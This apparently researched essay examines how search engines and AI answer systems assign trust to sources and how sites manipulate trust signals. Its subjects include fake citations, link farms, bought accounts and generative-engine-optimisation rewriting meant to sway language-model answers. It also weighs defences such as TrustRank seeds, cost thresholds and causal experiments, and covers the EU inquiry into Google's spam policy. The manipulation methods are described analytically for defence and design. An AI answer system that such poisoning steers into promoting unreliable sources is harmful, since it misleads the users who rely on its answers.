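- Looking up a source makes writers notice and correct their mistakes. If this explains the whole gap, the pages that had no citations rise to 80%, and the average improves by 15 percentage points.
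- Careful writers check their facts and also happen to cite sources. Careless writers can ask a language model to add references without changing anything else, so the average stays at 65%.

The data collected before the rule are identical in both cases, so the company can't tell from them whether the rule will encourage improvement or gaming. Miller and his co-authors prove a general version of this. They imagine a procedure that can always find a rule that encourages improvement if one exists, and use it to discover causes. To learn which of two linked features causes the other, they proceed as follows:

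1. They treat the second feature as the outcome, and make the first free to change and all the others too expensive to change.
2. They ask the procedure for a rule that improves the outcome.
3. If the procedure finds one, the first feature causes the second. If it reports that no such rule exists, the second causes the first.

A method that designs good incentives could also find the direction of every link in a network of causes, using one request per link. The proof assumes that people can always raise the average of an effect by changing its cause. Observational data alone generally can't show which way a link runs, so they can't be enough to design good incentives either. Miller and colleagues stress that the problem isn't impossible, since experiments can reveal causes, but they claim that a designer who ignores causes is unlikely to succeed.

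Citations can make a page more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. Even random citations increased trust. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations, although this may be partly because distrustful people are more likely to check.

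*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a GEO paper that presents a rewriting method, warns that others could misuse such techniques by fabricating citations or inserting unsupported claims. Its instructions to the rewriting model forbid invented quotations, sources and numbers. This rules out the worst fakes, but adding a real reference to a finished page may still leave the page's errors in place. An AI system could instead reward what Martinez calls citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. It would still have to judge whether the cited sources were right.

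Li and colleagues trained GEO Defender to demote rewritten pages, so it relies on the assumption that rewriting never makes a page more accurate.

### Rewarding a feature that only accompanies accuracy

A designer can sometimes get real improvement by rewarding a feature that doesn't cause it. For example, testing is what makes a vacuum cleaner review accurate, rather than printing measurements. But if testing makes convincing measurements much easier to produce, rewarding measurements will lead sites to test.

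Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical example. An agent can change a causal feature x, such as testing, and a visible feature z, such as printed measurements. The rule rewards only z. The cost of changing them by a and b is

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The agent's best response is to raise x by −C₁₂ and z by C₁₁, and the outcome improves by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is −0.5, doing both together is cheaper than doing them separately, and the site raises its testing by half a unit. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the two activities get in each other's way, perhaps because the same employee does both, and testing falls by half a unit. The same reward can therefore improve reviews in one market and make them worse in another.

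A designer can run an experiment to learn which case applies. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some researchers learn about causes by changing a rule over time and observing the response, while others compare the effects of rules that are already public. Both methods had been developed only for predicting quantities, not for sorting cases into classes. An AI search company could reward citations on randomly chosen topics for six months, then have fact-checkers compare accuracy on those topics with accuracy on the rest. The company would need correct answers for a random sample of pages, but not a list of reliable sites.

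### Five kinds of assumption

Defences against manipulated trust signals rely on five kinds of assumption, often several at once.

| Assumption | Example | What happens if it fails | Can a designer check it without knowing which sources are reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs: faking costs more than it earns | A fee for each account | One owner buys enough accounts to decide the result | Largely, by buying fakes and recording the price |
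| Honest share: enough sources are honest | The median rating | The attacker chooses the answer | No |
| Network: attackers have few links to honest sources | SybilRank | False accounts score about as well as real ones | Partly, by testing how readily people accept links from strangers |
| Trusted sources: the named sources are reliable | TrustRank's seeds | Trust flows to whatever a bad seed supports | No |
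| Causes: the rewarded feature makes sources more accurate | A preference for pages with citations | Pages gain the feature without becoming more accurate | Partly, by an experiment that uses known answers |

Assumptions about the cost of an attack are the easiest to check. Researchers have bought 50 citations for $300 and 13 promotional posts for $14. These prices are only upper limits, since somebody may know a cheaper method. But a designer doesn't need exact figures. In experiments on real data, Hardt and colleagues found that their defence still worked when their model of the costs was somewhat wrong.

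Prost shows how to calculate what a fake would have to cost. Take the earlier site that can buy batches of fake endorsements, each of which adds 3 points for number, subtracts 1 for trustworthiness and costs 0.2. If the score is a weighted average and w is the weight on number, a batch doesn't pay as long as

3w − (1 − w) ≤ 0.2

so w can be at most 0.3. The site can also buy an endorsement from an old account, which adds 2 points for trustworthiness. With w at 0.3, this adds 1.4 points to the score, so the old account would have to cost at least 1.4 for some weighting to be safe. In the example it costs 0.2. If the designer is unsure of the effects and thinks a batch might add as many as 4 points for number, the same calculation gives a required cost of 1.52. The designer can compare these figures with the price of old accounts without deciding which sources are honest. But attackers can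 invent methods that the calculation left out.

Several models of strategic behaviour assume that only changes that improve the outcome have a cost, and that larger improvements cost more. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function requires causal knowledge. In one of their examples, anyone with the function can tell which features are causal from the cost of raising and lowering each one.

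The honest share is much harder to check, because a dishonest majority can look exactly like an honest one. RobustRAG's guarantee, for example, holds only up to a certain number of bad passages, and RobustRAG can't count them. Prost's MagMell needs more than two thirds of the computers that approve its records to be honest, so it can tolerate three bad ones out of ten. Verifying a random sample would help a designer estimate the honest share, but the share may vary from query to query.

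Operators can see which accounts are linked, but they can't count the links between honest and false accounts without knowing which are false. A company could have test accounts send connection requests to real users and record how many accept. If 30% accept, the assumption that attackers have few links to honest people is probably wrong. A low rate would be weaker evidence that the assumption is right, since an attacker may be more persuasive than the company's testers.

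Verified samples count as trusted sources, as seeds do, because the designer has to trust whoever verified them. If two seeds contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Tests that limit the theories a forecaster may use don't fit neatly into the table, but they are closest to the assumptions about causes because they rely on the designer being right about how events come about.

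Combining defences helps if an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose three assumptions each have an independent 90% chance of holding. A defence that needs all three works 73% of the time. If each assumption supports a separate defence that could stop the attack alone, all three defences fail only once in 1,000 cases. But failures are often connected. If old accounts with many genuine friends become cheap to buy, an attacker can use them to lower his costs, outnumber the honest raters and gain links to honest people. Three of the five assumptions may then fail together.

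## Whether defences bring back the designer's judgments of reliability

A designer who computes trust from signals hopes to avoid deciding which sources are reliable. When sources manipulate those signals, the designer has to add defences, each of which rests on an assumption about costs, honest majorities, networks, trusted sources or causes. Those assumptions may commit the designer to deciding which sources are reliable after all.

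Whether defences bring back the designer's judgments of reliability depends on what counts as such a judgment. A defence might require the designer to name sources he trusts, as the TrustRank team did with its seeds, or to rely on a belief about a kind of source, such as that old sites are more accurate than new ones. Both are judgments of reliability. But a rule can also affect which sources the system trusts without being based on any belief about them. Every ranking rule has such effects, including PageRank with no defences, so the designer can't have hoped to avoid them.

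### The argument that they do

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule that uses only the signals and treats all sources alike can't tell honest sources from a good enough imitation.
2. To resist imitation, the designer must add something, such as seeds, a definition of manipulation or a standard that every source has to meet.
3. Each addition favours some sources, and he can justify it only by believing that those sources are more reliable.
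4. A designer who protects the procedure therefore relies on his own judgments of reliability.

The symmetry theorem and the example of the thirty review sites support the claim about imitation, but they describe the worst case. The claim is strongest for text, which is now easy to imitate, and weaker for signals such as years of dealings with real customers.

The step about justification is the most disputed, but it clearly holds for seeds. The TrustRank team required an identifiable authority behind each seed site, and so relied on a belief about a kind of source.

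A common standard can still favour established sources, even though it looks more neutral. Suppose a system accepts any source that scores at least 0.85 under beta reputation, which adds one success and one failure to each record. Two sources each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. The established one has answered 100 questions and needs 86 right answers, which it has a 93% chance of achieving. The newcomer has answered ten. Nine right answers would give it (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, so it needs all ten, which it has a 35% chance of achieving. The system therefore rejects 7% of established sources and 65% of equally accurate newcomers.

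The designer could start every record with nine successes and one failure instead. A newcomer with nine right answers out of ten would then score 0.9 and pass. But a fraudster who opened an account an hour ago would also start at 0.9 and pass before answering anything. Any choice of starting numbers is a judgment of how reliable an unknown source is likely to be, so the designer can't avoid that judgment by changing them.

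The designer might have another reason for giving newcomers little trust at first, however. Friedman and Resnick showed that treating newcomers poorly removes the advantage of abandoning a damaged name. A designer can accept this reason without believing that newcomers lie more than anyone else. This is an exception to the argument, though it doesn't help honest newcomers.

Unusual sources can suffer in the same way as new ones. Prost's screens lowered the scores of honest accounts with odd habits nearly three times as often as those of other honest accounts. Rules that reward agreement also penalise unorthodox sources, because a source that is right before everybody else disagrees with them just as a wrong one does.

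### An accurate newcomer beside a well-funded network

Ines, a retired engineer, has started a website where she publishes her measurements of lead in her town's tap water. Her figures are accurate, and one local blog links to her site. A company that sells water filters runs 40 websites under different names, all of which exaggerate the danger.

Under ordinary PageRank, the company can use its sites as a link farm and easily outrank her. Suppose a search engine restarts its random walks at the regional newspaper instead. The newspaper links to 50 pages, including the blog, and the blog links to 20 pages, including Ines's. With the usual 85% chance of following a link, she receives

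0.85/50 × 0.85/20 ≈ 0.0007

of the newspaper's score. The company buys links on three similar blogs, which gives one of its sites three times as much. Exchanging links with a helper site multiplies that by about 3.6, so the company's site ends up with 11 times Ines's score. The seed has made the company's other 38 sites useless for this purpose, but Ines still loses.

If the search engine had started instead from an engineers' association that also has 50 links, one of them to Ines, she would receive 0.017 of the association's score, and the company would have to buy links close to the association to match her score. Both seeds are respectable, and a designer who had never heard of Ines could choose either, but his choice would still determine what people read about their water.

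A fee for each site doesn't require a seed. If the 40 sites earn the company $100,000 a year, a fee of more than $2,500 per site would make the network unprofitable. Ines earns nothing from her site and might pay $300 a year to keep it, so any fee high enough to deter the company would also drive her away. Fees favour whoever has most to gain from being cited, which here is the company exaggerating the danger.

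Ines would do better under a score for past accuracy, as long as someone independent tested the water. If the system checked her figures against those of a utility that under-reported lead, it would count her accurate figures as mistakes. In Flint, Michigan, in 2015, state officials at first dismissed independent researchers' correct findings of high lead levels.

Ines's best hope is for a laboratory to test the water at a few dozen randomly chosen addresses, because the results would match her figures and contradict the company's. The designer would still have to judge the laboratory reliable, but he wouldn't need an opinion about Ines, the company or any other site on the subject. Other people could test that one judgment by sending samples to another laboratory.

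### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have long discussed a general version of the designer's difficulty. Roderick Chisholm introduced it in his 1973 lecture *The Problem of the Criterion* with a pile of apples. To separate the good apples from the bad, we need a test of goodness, but to check the test, we seem to need apples we already know are good. Chisholm thought knowledge raised the same problem, because we need a criterion to identify what we know and examples of knowledge to choose the criterion.

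Chisholm described three responses. Sceptics conclude that we can't start at all. "Methodists" start with a criterion and accept whatever passes it, while "particularists" start with clear examples of knowledge and look for a criterion that fits them. Chisholm, a particularist, admitted that his approach begged the question but thought every approach did. He objected that methodists have nothing to support their criterion when they adopt it.

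A designer who lists good sources resembles a particularist, who starts from judgments about particular cases. A designer who computes trust hopes to be a methodist, who starts from a general rule, but in practice he seldom remains one. The TrustRank team tested its formula by checking whether it separated sites that Gyöngyi had labelled good from those he had labelled spam. GEO Defender's training labels marked every original page as honest. If a new formula ranked casino adverts above medical textbooks on questions about heart disease, its designer would change the formula.

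The designer's judgments were therefore already in the system before anybody attacked it, at least in the tests he used to decide whether it worked. This weakens both the idea that defences bring those judgments back and the claim that a procedure without defences is neutral.

Procedures can still reduce the number of judgments a designer has to make. TrustRank used 178 seed sites to rank 31 million sites. The designer can choose seeds that hardly anyone disputes and use the formula to rank the rest, although a mistake about one seed then affects every site whose score depends on it.

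### Checking a source against itself

Judging sources by their track records may not remove the designer's judgments of reliability, even though results seem to decide who was right. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) explains why. Alston considers someone who argues that his senses are reliable because, on many occasions, he perceived that something was so and it was so. The argument isn't circular in the usual sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. But he had to use his senses to find out that things were as he perceived them.

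Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. But the argument can't persuade a doubter, because a believer in a crystal ball could defend the ball the same way, by using it to check its own predictions.

An AI system can end up judging a source by what it learned from that source, without its designer noticing. Suppose a language model learned most of what it knows about a rare disease from one encyclopaedia, and ten of the encyclopaedia's 100 articles on the disease contain errors. If the model checks the 100 articles for accuracy, it may judge nearly all of them correct, because it learned the errors from them.

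Some kinds of circular reasoning matter more than others. Everyone relies on the senses, so a designer who accepts a laboratory's readings isn't taking sides between Ines and the filter company. But if he accepts the utility's own figures in a dispute about whether it under-reports lead, he has effectively decided the dispute in the utility's favour. He should therefore check sources against evidence that doesn't come from any of the parties.

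### Judging costs and conduct instead of truth

The argument is that every defence favours sources the designer considers reliable. One reply is that an assumption about costs doesn't specify which sources are reliable, since a designer can find out what fake accounts cost without knowing who tells the truth.

The reply works well for false identities but less well for content. To check that good sites can produce detailed reviews more cheaply than bad ones, the designer has to identify some good sites and compare their costs with other sites' costs. Ines's case also shows that a fee can exclude an honest source even if the designer has no opinion about her.

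A related reply is that judging a source's conduct doesn't require judging whether its claims are true. For example, a search engine can penalise a page for hidden text even if every sentence on it is true.

Neil Levy, who writes about epistemic pollution, argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2021) that ordinary people could often use cues like Goldman's to find experts if others didn't counterfeit them. For example, some journals claim to review papers but print almost anything for a fee, and some associations have names that resemble those of respected professional bodies. People who trust the wrong expert or doubt the right one may therefore be reasoning well from bad cues, so Levy puts more hope in cleaning up the information environment than in teaching people to think more carefully.

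A rule about conduct can deal with journals that promise peer review and don't provide it, because an investigator can submit a nonsense paper and see whether anyone reads it. Small medical associations with grand names are harder to judge. Such an association may be a front for a company, or its members may be doctors who sincerely disagree with most of their colleagues. A rule can require it to disclose its funding and membership, but a designer who treats its sincere dissent as manipulation is judging who is right about medicine.

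Actual rules often mix judgments of conduct with judgments of content. Google defines much of its spam by purpose, which is a matter of conduct, but several definitions also require that the content has "little to no value" to users, so whoever applies them has to assess the content too. Rules about conduct also need a reason for forbidding one practice and allowing another. The most prominent dispute about such a rule is over how Google treats pages that publishers host for commercial partners.

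### Search neutrality

In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum were among the first to treat ranking as a political matter. They argued that search engines systematically favoured popular and wealthy sites and made others hard to find, which threatened the web's value as a public space. They doubted that competition would correct this and called for companies to disclose how they ranked pages, among other measures.

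In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined eight proposed principles of search neutrality and found that none worked well as a general rule. A search engine exists to put some sites above others, so it can't treat all sites equally. Grimmelmann thought the interests of users should matter more than those of websites that want visitors. He also warned that disclosure helps people who want to manipulate the ranking.

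Introna and Nissenbaum would object that a richer competitor has pushed Ines out of sight, and Grimmelmann could object that users are getting worse information. But Grimmelmann's objection applies only if somebody knows that her figures are accurate. Introna and Nissenbaum's objection would apply equally to a newcomer whose figures are wrong, so a rule that treats websites neutrally can conflict with giving users good answers.

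The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires one form of neutrality from Google, which must rank results under transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google had broken this rule by favouring its own services, such as shopping comparison and flight search, in its results. A regulator can investigate such favouritism by looking at who owns each service, but to decide whether Google treats spam fairly, it needs a view of what spam is.

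### The European inquiry into Google's spam policy

The European Commission opened an inquiry on 13 November 2025 into Google's site reputation abuse policy, which penalised pages that outsiders had placed on established sites to benefit from those sites' ranking. According to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, the Commission had found signs that Google was demoting news sites that carried material from commercial partners. In the Commission's view, the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate source of income, but opening the inquiry didn't mean it had found a breach.

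Google replied that when a payday lender pays to put its offers on a respected website, users think they are dealing with the website rather than the lender. In Google's view, letting anyone buy a better rank this way would hurt sites that compete with their own content, and many smaller publishers supported the policy. Google also pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar complaint and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

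The trade association News Media Europe answered Google's post with a close parody, *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). It gives the example of a local newspaper that publishes a sponsor's article to help pay for its reporting. It presents this as a legitimate use of the newspaper's existing audience and reputation, and calls Google's enforcement opaque.

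The two sides largely agree that a publisher with a good reputation is letting somebody else benefit from it for money. They disagree about whether this is an ordinary sale or a deception, and checking the facts in the sponsored articles wouldn't settle the question. To this extent, the argument is right that somebody must define manipulation, but the definition depends on a view about fair dealing as well as one about reliability.

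News Media Europe makes its own judgment of reliability when it says that if Google wanted trustworthy results, it should promote professional news publishers instead of demoting them. A search company that followed this advice would be trusting a whole category of sources because of what they are. It would also have to decide who counted as a professional, and Ines probably wouldn't qualify.

Google offered changes in the spring of 2026, and according to Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission asked interested parties to comment on them. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced on 28 August that separate ranking would replace this policy's penalties for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The change took effect on 30 August. Google does not separate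 pages automatically, and separated pages don't immediately lose the benefit of the main site.

Google has kept the policy and still applies the penalties outside the area. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google was less positive, warning that too broad a reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

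The Commission says it will monitor the new approach. In October 2026, SMARTmania's Czech report *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů* still described the dispute as open. It added that Google and the Commission were discussing how the principles of the separate July decision should apply to Google's AI answers.

ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from a think tank that opposes much of the DMA, criticises the European position. It argues that poor pages may again benefit from their hosts' reputation. This is plausible, especially while separated pages keep some of that benefit, but ITIF offers no measurements of search results since the change.

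PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* argues that large and small publishers are protected unequally. It describes a meeting at which Google staff admitted to independent publishers that ranking changes had unintentionally destroyed good sites, but offered no immediate remedy, while large publishers got a European inquiry. The article is strongly partisan and relies on attendees' accounts of the meeting, but it illustrates how the burden of errors can depend on who has the resources to complain.

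Separate ranking requires less judgment than a penalty, because a reviewer has to decide only whether the page really belongs to the host, not whether it deserves to rank lower. A mistake may also do less harm, since a good page can still earn a place on its own. But it has to do so with fewer links and a shorter history, much like Ines.

### Letting users choose the seeds

A designer can let each user choose the seeds instead of choosing them for everyone. Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien founded in 1999, used a method that would allow this. Members certified one another, and the site used maximum flow from a few seed accounts to decide whose certificates counted. The number of false accounts that could get in depended on how many honest members had certified them by mistake, not on how many accounts the attacker created. Advogato's operator chose the seeds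 for the certificates, but the same calculation can start from any account.

Personalised PageRank can also start from a seed that the user chooses, so the designer wouldn't have to name any reliable sources. A neighbour of Ines who trusts the engineers' association could start there and find her site, while someone who trusts the newspaper could start with that.

But users may end up in closed circles. Suppose the web consists of two equally large camps, and 2% of the links in each lead to the other. If a user's random walks begin in his own camp and have a 15% chance of restarting at each step, the share of trust that reaches the other camp is

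½ × (1 − 0.15/(1 − 0.85 × 0.96)) ≈ 9%

where 0.96 is 1 minus twice the share of links that cross. A user who starts among people who deny that lead is dangerous will therefore give them about 91% of his trust.

Longer walks, with fewer restarts, can bring the results from different starting points closer together. With a 5% chance of restarting, the other camp gets 22%, and its share approaches 50% as the chance approaches zero. But restarts also protect against manipulation, as they did against the colluding pair in the EigenTrust example. The designer who sets the chance of a restart therefore decides how strongly users' choices affect their results and how much protection they get, even if users choose every seed themselves.

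Users may also be bad at choosing whom to trust. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) describes fields in which only an expert can recognise an expert. Outsiders have no test for expertise in these fields and can't borrow one from a neighbouring field. Nguyen thinks a beginner can still make some progress by looking for people whose judgments make sense to him. But if his sense of the subject is poor, he may choose bad teachers, who make it worse, and then rely on that worsened sense to choose his next teachers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

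A system with user-chosen seeds could speed up the process by immediately finding everyone the bad teachers endorse. The danger is smaller for questions like Ines's, because outsiders can use a laboratory test to tell who is right. It is greater for moral or artistic questions, which may have no such test.

Users who start with different seeds can still reach similar estimates of a source's reliability if they share results. Suppose reliable sources answer 95% of questions correctly and unreliable ones 60%. One user thinks there is a 90% chance that Ines is reliable, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Each correct answer multiplies both users' odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. After Ines answers ten questions correctly, the first user's estimate is 99.9% and the second's is 96%.

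This works only if both users accept the same answers as correct. If each user takes the correct answers from his own seeds, the two can see the same ten predictions and end up disagreeing more. Bridging avoids choosing between the camps by rewarding claims that both approve of, but a claim that one camp rejects can still be true.

Many users will probably never choose seeds. Someone who asks an AI system about a water filter wants an answer, and may not know which engineers' association to trust. The system then needs default seeds, which its designer has to choose.

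### Judgments that others can challenge

A designer can admit that he makes judgments and reply that others can inspect, challenge and correct them. On this view, the problem with a list of good sources is that its author may be wrong and nobody can correct him. The objection is much weaker if he publishes his seed sources and his reasons, hears appeals, and changes his mind when the evidence requires it.

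Under its new rules, Google promises to answer reconsideration requests in the European Economic Area quickly and to explain its reasoning in more detail. Eligible site owners can also take disputes to mediation. These procedures make it easier to correct a mistaken penalty, but whoever hears the appeal still needs a standard for deciding it.

They are less useful to someone like Ines, because no reviewer has acted against her site. She has a low score and may never learn that a different seed would have raised it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, notes that publishers complained most loudly about manual penalties because each one falls on a named site. The effects of an automatic rule are harder to see and so harder to contest, even if they are just as large.

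Publishing the judgments also helps attackers. If the filter company knows that the search engine starts from the newspaper, it knows where to buy links. The designer can limit the damage by publishing only the criteria for choosing seeds and letting outside auditors check the list itself, though users then have to trust the auditors.

Keeping the judgments implicit has a drawback too, because it can make them harder to challenge. Critics can ask why none of the 178 named seeds is in Africa, for example. They can't easily find a similar bias in a reranker that learned from thousands of labelled pages, and its designer may not know about it either.

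The designer can also look for his own mistakes by giving newcomers a trial. Suppose an AI search system uses a randomly chosen new source in 2% of its answers and has independent checkers check the source's claims. If one in five of these sources is reliable, about 1.6% of answers will draw on an unreliable newcomer during the trial, but the system can discover people like Ines without waiting for an established site to link to them. The designer has to limit trials on dangerous subjects, such as drug doses. He also has to make it hard to enter many sites, or the filter company would enter all 40 of its own.
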